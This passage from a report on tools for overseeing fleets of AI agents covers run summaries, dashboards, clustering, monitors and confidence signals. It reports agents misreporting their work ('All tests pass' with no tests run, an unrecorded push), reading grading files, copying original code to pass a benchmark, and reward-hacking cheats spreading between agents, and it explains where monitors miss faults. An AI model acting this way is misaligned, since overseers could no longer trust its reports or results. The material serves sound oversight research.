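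The participants also knew that every run had failed, so the study couldn't measure how often DiLLS would lead someone to suspect a sound run. That matters a great deal in a fleet where 99.8% of runs are sound. The table probably still helped people find real planning problems, since it puts plans that are far apart in the log side by side. The size of that benefit is unknown, and measuring it would require runs whose faults the researchers had established beforehand, as well as some runs with no faults.

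Other experiments have used questions with known answers. In a test by Yan and colleagues with 20 people, 95% of answers were correct with VibeTrace, against 76% with an ordinary log, and people took 44 seconds per question rather than 100. This is firmer evidence that a well-organised trace helps people find things. But a question directs attention to part of the run, and no one would ask a reviewer of the invoice run how many pages of results there were.

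### AgentGUI's parallel views and automated manager

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, take a different approach and offer several views of the same run side by side. AgentGUI displays agents as workers in a cartoon office, each with a desk. Clicking on a desk opens four views of the agent's trace:

- An activity feed separates reasoning, tool requests and tool responses by their appearance, so that a person can skim them.
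- A timeline shows how long the agent spent on each part of the work.
- A debugging view lists every call to the model and the number of tokens it used.
- A console shows only the commands and code that the agent ran.

These views suit different questions, such as why a run took so long or which command changed a file, and none of them is a summary of another. They are less helpful to a reviewer who doesn't yet have a question, because nothing on the screen ranks one view above the rest.

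Eight people tested AgentGUI against the standard dashboard for the same agents, answering 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs. They averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the difference. The quiz also included directions to the relevant information. This was a fair way to compare two unfamiliar interfaces, but it removed much of the searching that a reviewer has to do.

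AgentGUI also has an automated manager, a language model that checks runs against their requirements. The manager turns the task into verifiable criteria, gathers evidence from the trace and the agent's files, and judges each criterion against that evidence. It then writes a report and either marks the task as solved or tells the agent to read the report and continue. People can ask for an audit or set the manager to inspect unfinished work at regular intervals.

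To test it, Zhao and colleagues gave small models an invented patient's records in 98 files and asked for 15 documents based on them, repeating the task 50 times with each model. One audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 92% to 98% for one with 9 billion. The smaller model had often tried to save its documents where it had no write permission. The manager found that the files were missing and told the model to try again. Audits used at most 1% of the tokens.

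This is a good result for a check that uses few resources, but the test was easy in two respects. The scoring program checked only whether the documents existed, so it would have counted a document full of wrong figures as complete. The manager also audited only runs that the program had already found incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show how often the manager would approve a bad run if nobody had told it that something was missing.

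Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model decide whether tool logs supported the claims in agents' reports, then judged 99 of the harder claims by hand. They accepted 36% of these, while the model accepted 67%. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one may do better. But most of its errors favoured the agents, and wrongly accepting a claim is more dangerous for an overseer than wrongly rejecting one.

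### Which faults survive a summary

A summary of the invoice run with three levels, divided by plan, might look like this.

| Level | Steps | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1–12 | Sent 47 of 50 reminders. Three addresses failed. Saved the list, total €41,200. |
| Find the invoices | 2–4 | Completed. Found 50 overdue invoices. |
| Send the reminders | 5–9 | Partly failed. The mail server refused 3 messages twice. |
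| Save the list | 10–12 | Completed. Saved 50 invoices and checked them. |
| Trace | 1–12 | Every call and reply, including the text "1–50 of 68" |

The three failed addresses appear at every level of summary, including the highest. The mail server returned an error, the agent spent two more steps trying to get around it, and the action ended without reaching its goal, so a summariser that missed the first sign would have several more chances to notice the failure.

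The first level above the trace leaves out the 18 missing customers, although there are six times as many of them. The only sign of them is a few characters at the bottom of a long page. No tool returned an error and the agent never reacted to the text, so later steps don't mention it. "Found 50 overdue invoices" is true, but "checked" is misleading. The agent compared the spreadsheet with its own incomplete list, and a reader would reasonably take the word to mean that the list was right.

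Shortening steps can lose a detail like this just as merging them can. *TraceSIR* (2026) keeps every step of a trace and shortens any thought, action or result that is too long. This preserves the order of events and would keep step 3. But such a system would shorten the long results page, and the line about 68 invoices would remain only if the model identified it as important.

Researchers who use agents have run into the same problem. One person Suh and colleagues interviewed found by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. The experiment ran without an error, so a summary saying it had been completed would have been correct.

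Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports on 5,115 programming sessions mentioned an average of 9.4% of the logged actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Their method also matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence that covered ten edits counted as covering one. The figure is best read as a measure of how little detail the reports contain, and most of the missing actions were probably routine.

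The claims in the reports are more worrying. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and had never run them. In another it reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no command that would have done so. Reports also tended to resemble the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it, so a reviewer may find that a report matches the plan even though the agent did something else.

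These findings concern reports by the agents that did the work. A separate summariser that reads the tool log is more likely to detect that no test ran, but if it also reads the agent's final report, it may just repeat the agent's claim.

### Rules for a summary that can be checked

Every summary leaves things out, but giving all summaries the same fields can make some omissions visible. A summariser that found no evidence of testing can avoid the subject in free text, but if there is a field for tests, it has to enter something or leave a gap that the reviewer can see.

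*GenMem* (2026), which describes a system for agents that learn from earlier runs, includes a template of this kind. Its fields cover the steps that most affected the answer, the evidence or calculation behind it, signs of failure, and places where the evidence is weak. Even for a correct run, the summariser must record what could still be wrong. If the trace contains only an answer, the summariser must mark the run as low in evidence and may not make up a procedure. The template also forbids inventing tools or sources. A model can break these rules, so the fields need to be backed by something that software can check.

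A summary can support each claim with a link to its evidence. A claim about an action, such as "sent 47 reminders", should link to the tool call. For a claim about an outcome, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking to the action that verified the outcome, and marking the claim if no such action exists. "All tests pass" would have to link to a test run, and a simple program could detect that there wasn't one. To support a claim that an agent did *not* change a file, the software has to search the whole log for any action that touched the file.

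A link shows where the evidence is, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim. The summary of the invoice run could link "checked" to step 12, where the agent did check the spreadsheet, but a reader could misunderstand what it was checked against. The claim should therefore name what the agent compared, as in "Spreadsheet matches the agent's list".

The summary also needs separate marks for work that is done, failed, not attempted or unknown. Whether an action failed or was never attempted affects what the reviewer does next. If the agent tried to send a reminder and the server refused it, the address needs correcting, but a reminder that the agent never tried to send may only need another instruction. DiLLS has marks for completed, failed and unattempted actions, but none for unknown. Without an unknown mark, the summariser has to choose between success and failure even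 when the trace doesn't show which occurred.

"Unknown" works best as the starting value, changing to "done" only when there is evidence. This rule gives a different account of the invoice task's requirements from the earlier summary.

| Requirement | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find every overdue invoice | Unknown | No step confirms that the list is complete |
| Email each customer on the list | Done for 47, failed for 3 | Steps 7 and 9 |
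| Save the list | Done | Step 11 |
| Give the correct total | Unknown | Step 10 used a list that may be incomplete |

The summariser can produce this table without noticing the text "1–50 of 68", because it only has to look for a step that confirms the list is complete and fail to find one. A reviewer who sees "unknown" in the first row has a reason to open step 3. The method still fails if the summariser accepts step 12 as confirmation. Agents also leave many small things unverified, and if most rows in most summaries are marked "unknown", reviewers will soon stop looking at them. The mark is most useful for requirements where a mistake would have serious consequences.

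### The dispute over Claude Code's file names

In early 2026, a change to Claude Code led to a public argument over how much detail an agent should show by default. Anthropic had shortened the tool's display, replacing file names with lines such as "Read 3 files". *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reports that the details were still in the session logs on users' computers, and that a developer built an open-source tool to display them again.

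Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change on the forum Hacker News in February and called it progressive disclosure. He wrote that when Claude Code first came out, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Now it could run for hours or days, and the output overwhelmed people in a terminal window. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month before its release. Cherny said most users preferred it but gave no figures, and the people who replied were self-selected, so one can't tell from the thread how common either opinion was.

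The objections were more specific than a wish for more output. One chief technology officer works on a large codebase in which files with "payment" in their names belong to unrelated parts of the business, so the first files Claude opens show whether it has understood the request. This developer wanted to see the file names for a few seconds before moving on to another session. Another developer asked what use it was to know that Claude had read two files.

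That question shows the weakness of the new line. The count is accurate, but a developer could almost never tell from a count that the agent was in the wrong place, and could often tell from whether a file name was familiar. Similarly, "Read 50 of 68" would have been far more useful than "Found 50 overdue invoices". When a designer shortens a line, the part to keep is whatever a reviewer could recognise as wrong.

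Anthropic first directed users to "verbose" mode, which at the time also displayed a lot of other material. A blind developer explained that this didn't help because a screen reader speaks every line in order, so its users can't skim the output and now had to choose between too little information and far too much. Cherny replied that the team had changed verbose mode to restore the file names without the model's reasoning, and had moved the fuller detail behind a keyboard shortcut. Some users still found it hard to keep their place when switching between views, a problem DiLLS tries to solve with highlighting and animation.

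Cherny argued that people need less detail as models make fewer mistakes. That is reasonable for a developer who has to scroll past hundreds of correct steps. But rarer mistakes are also harder to find, and a person who sees only counts is less likely to notice one in time to interrupt. Cherny also wrote that models weren't yet good enough to hide everything. Later that spring, Anthropic also turned off the summaries of Claude's thinking by default in interactive sessions, with a setting to bring them back.

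## Building an overview of many agents

A summary makes a single run quick to read, but a large fleet produces too many summaries to read. If the summariser wrote 30 words about each of the hypothetical fleet's 10,000 daily runs, reading them all would take about 21 hours, and the two reviewers have ten hours between them. The overview therefore has to combine runs, which software can do in three ways.

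| Method | What a reviewer sees | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | How much happened, and whether it is rising or falling | Anything nobody chose to count |
| Clusters of similar runs | The kinds of work agents do, including unexpected kinds | Single unusual runs |
| Summaries of summaries | Patterns across runs, described in words | Details that the run summaries left out, and many that they kept |

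### Counts and rates

Counts are easy to produce, and a reviewer can open a total to find the runs behind it. But a total doesn't show why it changed. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (January 2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic's July 2026 update lists 11.4 million for the following six months. Abuse may have grown nearly eightfold, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it or stricter about it.

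Another problem with counting successes is that the count includes runs in which the agent succeeded in the wrong way. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes software that records every program an agent starts and every network connection it makes. Among runs that passed all their tests, 7% had read the files used for grading and 18% had done things unrelated to the task.

A chart of how a number varies between runs can reveal more than its total or average. Suppose the invoice agent from the previous section does the same job for 300 companies and never opens the second page of results. The average number of invoices per run would look normal. A bar chart of the counts would show a tall bar at exactly 50 and nothing above it, and a reviewer could guess that the agent was stopping at the end of the first page. A single run wouldn't reveal this, because 50 is a believable number of overdue invoices.

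### GitLab's dashboard

The AI Governance Dashboard in GitLab, a platform where companies store and change their software, is an example of an overview built from counts. It was in beta as of October 2026. According to GitLab, three tiles at the top cover either the last week or the last 30 days, and each shows a daily trend and a comparison with the previous period. Below them are cards with more detail, four of which appear in GitLab's engineering record *Enable ai_governance_dashboard by default for the 19.4 beta rollout*.

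| Tile or card | What it covers | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (tile) | How many agents ran | Did they stay within their instructions? |
| Sessions (tile) | How many sessions they started | How many produced a correct result? |
| Tool calls (tile) | How many calls they made | Was an agent working, or repeating a call that kept failing? |
| AI agent inventory | Which agents people use | Did an approved agent do something nobody approved? |
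| Developer activity | Who uses agents | Did that person check the results? |
| Project exposure | Which projects have the most agent activity | Which project suffered the most damage? |
| Audit logs | Records of agent sessions | Which session should a reviewer open first? |

The engineering record describes a smaller planned first version, with two tiles and only GitLab's own agents. The October description also covers outside agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

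GitLab built the dashboard for people who have to tell an auditor who ran an agent, what it did and who is accountable. The counts suit that purpose but are less useful for finding faults, because a project where agents made a thousand harmless edits will rank above one where an agent made a single disastrous deletion.

Drilling down helps only partly. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, each row in the session list gives the agent type, project, number of recorded events and start time. A reviewer can filter the list by project, date or person, but the rows don't show how a session ended. GitLab's software does produce some of this information, and GitLab suggests that platform engineers label sessions by status and tool calls by success. Adding those labels to the tiles would answer some of the questions in the table, though a session that finished normally could still have produced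 the wrong result. A team also has to switch on storage before any sessions are saved, and for some kinds of work GitLab keeps only details such as timing and tool names, without the prompts or responses.

Even simple counts can contradict each other. While preparing the first version of GitLab's AI Governance dashboard, developers found that two cards ignored the filter for agent type (*Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta*). The tiles would have counted only GitLab's own agents, while the cards beneath them counted every agent. The developers fixed this, but a reviewer couldn't have detected the mismatch from the numbers alone. An overview should therefore label every count with the runs it covers.

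### When the failure rate falls and one group gets worse

A rate for the whole fleet can improve while some agents get worse. Suppose the hypothetical fleet does only two jobs, answering questions about orders and issuing refunds. A run counts as failed if the agent gives up or an automatic check rejects the result. This week a delivery company is running late, so many more customers are asking where their parcels are. The table compares one day this week with the same day last week.

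| Task | Runs last week | Failed | Failure rate | Runs this week | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 6,000 | 120 | 2% | 8,500 | 170 | 2% |
| Refunds | 4,000 | 320 | 8% | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| Whole fleet | 10,000 | 440 | 4.4% | 10,000 | 350 | 3.5% |

The fleet's overall failure rate has fallen by about a fifth since last week, but refunds now fail 50% more often. The overall rate fell only because easy questions now make up 85% of the work, up from 60%. Failure counts for each type of task would also be misleading, since failed refunds dropped from 320 to 180. Breaking down the failure rate by type of task reveals the problem.

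A reviewer who opens the refund row could split it by software version. Suppose 1,000 of this week's refunds ran on the old version and 80 failed, which is the usual 8%. The other 500 ran on a new version and 100 failed, or 20%. The new version is the likely cause of the extra failures, unless it handled harder refunds.

The overview could also correct for the change in workload by applying this week's failure rates to last week's mix of tasks. That gives 6% (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12%), up from 4.4%. Epidemiologists use the same method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations with different mixes of ages. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes similar breakdowns for institutions that use AI, including how often experts override its output in each type of task. In one of its examples, a lender might find that AI assessments of mortgage applicants are well supported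 by evidence in simple cases but poorly supported when the applicant has been bankrupt.

Breaking the data down in too many ways produces false signals. Ten tasks, five versions and 20 customers make 1,000 combinations, with an average of ten runs a day in each. A single failure among ten runs would appear as a 10% failure rate for that combination. A few fixed breakdowns, such as task and version, are enough for the first screen, and reviewers can ask for others when they have a reason to.

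### Clusters of similar runs

A breakdown needs predefined categories, but clustering software forms its own groups, so it can reveal kinds of activity that nobody thought to count. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff having to read their conversations. Clio works in five steps.

1. It extracts attributes of each conversation. Software counts simple ones, such as the number of turns, and a language model describes others, such as the topic.
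2. A second model converts each topic description into a list of numbers, chosen so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups descriptions with similar numbers into clusters.
3. A language model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
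5. An analyst explores them as a tree or a map, and can colour the clusters by an attribute, such as how often Claude refused the request.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics. It assigned them to broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test is good evidence that Clio can recover common topics, but it doesn't measure how well Clio finds unusual ones. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

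Clusters can also reveal misuse that is invisible in a single conversation. Clio produced a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to object. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

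Most clusters in a fleet will show routine work, so a reviewer needs a way to decide which to open. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of agents and highlights what one group does more than the others. It reduces each tool call to two short lines about what the agent did and why, leaving out file and project names so that the same action in two projects appears in the same place on a map. It then colours the areas where one group is over-represented.

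On a programming test called Commit0, one such area came mainly from the model MiniMax-M2.5. The agent had searched the project's saved history for the original code and copied it instead of writing its own. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score dropped from 50% to 18.8%. In three sets of runs, a person following the tool's suggested order would have reached a confirmed fault after an average of one, three and four actions respectively, compared with six, 29 and 91 in random order.

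The refund fleet could use the same method to compare the new software version with the old one. The method works badly if every group has the same fault, because then no group stands out. It can also miss a fault that occurs in only a few runs, which may not form a visible area on the map.

### Privacy limits and rare events

Privacy rules make rare events even harder to find. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, because a description of a small group might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 chats as an example of such a minimum.

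If each cluster needed at least 50 runs, the hypothetical fleet's overview could lose all 20 of the day's faulty runs. If they all had the same fault and formed a cluster, the software would delete it for being too small. Combining three days of runs would produce a cluster of 60, large enough to keep, but by then some of the damage would be three days old. If the 20 runs had different faults, they wouldn't form a cluster. K-means puts every run in some cluster, so it would group each faulty run with the sound runs it most resembled. If the software also required a minimum number of customers per cluster, a fault that affected only one customer would stay hidden however often it happened.

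Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and a final check that removes clusters containing private information. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, so only a few authorised staff may see them. A company could likewise give its reviewers an overview without minimum cluster sizes and share a more restricted version with everyone else.

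These limits matter more as more people gain access to the system, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers use it for studies. Annamalai and colleagues caution that even several layers of these protections don't guarantee privacy.

### Summaries of summaries

Clio shows patterns across many users. Anthropic built another system, hierarchical summarization, to examine one user's activity at a time. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) explain that the company needed it when Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. Anthropic designed it to catch customers misusing Claude, not to find Claude's own mistakes.

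A request to click a button on a web page might come from someone testing the page or from someone running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic's existing classifiers judged each interaction separately, and every click looks harmless by itself. The new system combines the interactions in two stages.

To write an interaction summary, a language model reads one interaction, meaning everything sent to Claude and Claude's response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including screenshots. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and follows a fixed format that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.

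**Usage summaries.** A single request to a model can hold hundreds of these short summaries, usually all from the same user, and the model combines them into a report. The report breaks down the types of activity, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions, so that a person can check it against the originals.

The summariser's instructions also define tiers of harm, with examples of each. The model assigns a tier, and Anthropic uses the tiers to choose which reports people should read. The model must also flag plainly harmful activity that the instructions don't list, and in one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Anthropic keeps the exact instructions secret so that users can't write requests designed to fool the summariser. It also restricts access to the summaries as tightly as to the original conversations.

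Staff checked the interaction summaries by comparing them with the originals and rating them on a four-point scale. They rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge whether there was harm, counting summaries with minor defects. These results are impressive for a model from 2024, but they depend on the question the raters were asked. A summary of the invoice run could be complete enough to show that the user wasn't doing anything harmful and still fail to mention that 18 customers were missing. A company that wants to catch its agents' mistakes would have to run its own test, with raters looking for mistakes.

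Small error rates also add up. If 4% of interaction summaries are inaccurate, a report based on 300 of them will include about 12 inaccurate ones. Those errors may not matter for a claim about what a user mostly does, which the other 288 summaries would support, but an error matters a great deal when a claim depends on one interaction.

The usage summaries were harder to test. A rater can compare an interaction summary with one original, but a usage summary makes general claims about hundreds of interactions, and checking them all would mean doing the reading that the system was meant to avoid. Anthropic's reviewers instead tested the reports as they used them. They read a report first, and if they agreed that it pointed to possible misuse, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample mattered because a model that has reached a wrong conclusion about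 a user can still find examples that seem to support it.

Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable but gave no figure. They also used the reviewers' judgments to measure the precision and recall of the harm tiers. This procedure would catch false alarms more easily than misses, because reviewers checked the original interactions only when a report looked suspicious. If the first stage had left out misuse, the report would have looked harmless and nobody would have checked the interactions behind it.

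A later experiment supports the method. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors, which are language models that watch an agent for harmful behaviour, on malicious tasks such as disabling a computer's firewall. The monitors typically caught between 65% and 85% of the tasks. Hierarchical summarization improved their detection, and the newer of two monitor models gained more from it. But each test involved a single task, so the result doesn't show how well a report covers hundreds of runs. The experiment also scored monitors only on how many malicious tasks they caught, and a monitor can raise that number by flagging more tasks of every kind, including harmless ones.

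The improvement may occur because irrelevant material can distract a monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which monitors often did better when they saw less of what an agent had done.

Shortening can also lose detail, which *SAUCE* (2026) measured in summaries of telephone conversations. When transcription and translation errors damaged the text, the summarising model often wrote general statements that were still accurate but left out the details. A test of accuracy alone would hardly detect the change. Summaries of summaries may have the same problem, since the second model works from text that has already lost detail. In the refund example, "Agents processed refunds, with some failures" would be accurate for both weeks.

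### Display levels from industrial control rooms

Counts, clusters and written reports must share the limited space on the screen. Power stations and chemical plants have a similar problem, since each operator has a thousand or more readings, and their designers have developed a standard way to arrange displays. Processing Magazine's *Bridging the gap between automation and operator awareness in the process industries* explains that the industry standard ISA-101 calls for a formal hierarchy, usually with four levels. The right-hand column of the table adapts these levels to a fleet of agents.

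| Level | In a control room | In a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything one operator is responsible for | All runs, with failure rates by task |
| 2 | One unit, such as a reactor, with its controls | One task, such as refunds, with a way to pause it |
| 3 | One piece of equipment, for diagnosing a problem | One run and its summary |
| 4 | Diagnostics for single sensors and parts | The trace |

According to Processing Magazine, most companies have mainly Level 3 and 4 displays, so operators need many screens to keep track of the whole plant. *Modern DCS Graphics* (Allen, 2017) calls this a "keyhole" effect and says a good Level 1 display can reduce it. The programmer with seven terminal windows also has trouble keeping track of everything.

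The levels are fixed, so an operator sees the same gauges in the same places every day. Hollifield, in *How to Maximize Operator Effectiveness with a High-Performance HMI*, recommends marking the normal range on each gauge so that operators can see at a glance which readings are outside it, even before an alarm sounds. Bright colours should appear only when something is abnormal. Operators don't control anything from Level 1, and go down to Level 2 to act.

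Counts probably belong at the top of a fleet overview, with clusters and written reports further down. A failure rate can stay in the same place with its usual range beside it, which makes a change easier to spot. Clustering software may group similar work differently from one day to the next, and a model may describe the same activity in new words. A reviewer then can't easily tell whether the agents have changed or only the description.

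A rule can also set the order of items. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) includes a sample dashboard for 12 agents, with a table sorted by how much attention each needs. The top row shows an agent that the system can't reach and marks its last known task as out of date. Without that mark, an agent that crashed an hour ago would still seem to be working.

The evidence for these displays is encouraging but limited. In 2009 the Electric Power Research Institute had several operators deal with abnormal situations in a simulator of a coal-fired power plant, using both their familiar screens and new ones. Hollifield reports that they performed significantly better in several respects with the new screens. The plant had trained its operators for a decade to cut output quickly by half using a dozen screens, and they found two purpose-built screens far superior for the job. This result is more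 convincing because their long practice should have favoured the old screens. But Hollifield, a consultant who advises companies on such displays, gives no figures. The test also changed the colours, gauges and levels together, so it can't show how much the levels contributed.

A power station also has the advantage that its sensors measure temperature and pressure directly, whereas a fleet has no sensor for whether an agent's work is correct.

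### Links between agents

Agents that share files or messages can pick up faults from one another, and a list of separate runs doesn't show this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, and forbade them to tailor their code to the tests. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example with code that returned the wrong answer whenever it recognised the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report that the task was impossible.

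In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

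An overview that counted passed tests would show the spread of cheating as an improvement, because the cheating solutions pass and the honest ones fail. A reviewer who had found one cheat could use the links between agents to identify the six that saw it. At a rate of 44%, two or three of those six would also have cheated, whereas probably none would have in a group of six without a cheating neighbour.

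These links are still useful after someone rejects the faulty work. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more. With these warnings, the cheating rate in the networks was 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

The spread depended heavily on the model and the task. All the agents in the networks used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Apart from the agents next to the planted cheat, Vaid didn't choose at random which agents had cheating neighbours, so influence may not explain the whole difference between 44% and 2%. However, a more tightly controlled experiment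 also found evidence of influence. When Vaid added a single accepted cheat to the record that agents could read, cheating by another model, gpt-4.1, rose from 9% to 86%.

To show links between agents, the software has to record them. The parent links in a trace show which agent started another, but an agent can also copy a cheat from a shared file written by an agent it has no other connection with. The record therefore needs to include which run wrote each shared file and which runs read it. The display could put a number beside each faulty run, showing how many other runs had read its output, and open a list of those runs when a reviewer clicks the number. This would be more practical than a map of every link, which would be unreadable with 10,000 runs.

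## Picking out low-confidence, borderline and surprising actions

An overview can point reviewers to a group of runs, such as refunds made by a new software version, but they still have to choose which runs to open and where in each trace to look. Some agents stop and ask when they are unsure. For agents that don't, oversight software can flag an action because the agent has low confidence in it, because it is borderline, or because it is surprising. An action can have any one of these properties without the other two.

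### What each signal measures

| Signal | Meaning | How software computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent is unsure, or decides differently when it repeats a step | The agent's stated chance of success, or the share of repeated samples that agree |
| Borderline | The action lies close to the line between allowed and forbidden | The distance between a score or an amount and the limit |
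| Surprising | The action is improbable given the agent's role, task and history | Surprisal, which is −log2 p, where p is the action's probability |

The simplest way to measure confidence is to have the agent state, from 0 to 100, how likely it is to succeed. The software can also have the agent choose its next action several times without carrying it out, and count how many choices agree. If the agent picks the same customer account in six of eight samples, agreement is 75%. Sampling multiplies the compute needed, and it can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. The invoice agent that never opened the second page of results could reach the same wrong total in all eight samples.

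Distance from a limit is easy to compute when the rule contains a number. If an agent may refund up to €500, a refund of €495 is €5 from the limit. For vaguer rules, a classifier can supply the number. If it scores each action's risk from 0 to 1 and blocks everything at 0.5 or above, an action that scores 0.48 is borderline. The agent may be sure about that action, but the classifier's verdict is in doubt, so a person's judgment is worth more here than on an action that scores 0.05. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a tool that scores how well prompts match an agent's intended tasks and has people label alerts near the boundary first. By the paper's estimate, this cuts the labelling work to a tenth, but the estimate is theoretical and no user study has tested it.

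Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A tool call with a probability of 0.5 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores about 10.

The difficult part is finding p. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) takes it directly from the agent's model. The agent could call one of 16 tools or reply to the user. The model's next-word probabilities gave the chance that it would start a tool call, and its probabilities for the tool names divided that chance among the tools. But a probability from the agent's own model mostly measures how ready the agent was to act, which is close to confidence. An agent that has just read a malicious instruction might give a forbidden transfer a probability of 0.99. To measure surprise as the table defines it, p should come from records of earlier runs, or from a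 separate model that knows the agent's job.

The result also depends on how the software describes the action. The €400 refund for a €40 order gets a high score only if the description includes both the refund amount and the order price.

Averaging the scores of a run's many steps hides the one step that matters. If 59 steps score 1 bit and one scores 10, the average is 1.15 bits. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found that averaging numerical descriptions of all the steps in a run made abnormal runs hard to tell from valid ones. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a run by its worst steps. It also warns that surprisal stays low when an agent confidently repeats itself or ignores what a tool returned, so it measures repetition and mismatch separately and gives each step the highest of its scores.

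### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, it should succeed in about 80% of the runs where it states 80% confidence. The table shows 100 runs by an invented agent that is badly calibrated.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 35 points |
| 80% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 30 points |
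| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of runs in each row. Here it is 0.4 × 35 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 25 percentage points, or 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome of each run (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. This agent scores 0.32, while an agent that gave 50% confidence on every run would score 0.25.

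A company can correct overconfidence using past results, for example by displaying 60% whenever an agent reports 95%. This makes the number more accurate but doesn't help a reviewer choose between two runs that both got 95%. To choose between runs, the reviewer needs confidence scores that are higher for successful runs than for failed ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

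### How well agents predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished patch, without running it, and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, they told the second copy to look for bugs before estimating.

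| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | About 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | About 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | About 47% |

Every method Kaddour and colleagues tried had a Brier score above 0.25, so always answering 50% would have scored better. The ordinary estimates also ranked the patches poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Recalibration cut the error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01 but couldn't improve the ranking. The recalibrated estimates would have been accurate on average, but a reviewer could hardly have used them to choose which patch to open.

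Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for bad patches, which is what a reviewer needs, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

These models are about a year old. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three newer open-weight models to estimate their chance of success at command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, the strongest, overestimated by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The other two, both small models, overestimated by between 22 and 41 points. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, estimated its chance of success at 88% and failed all 32 attempts.

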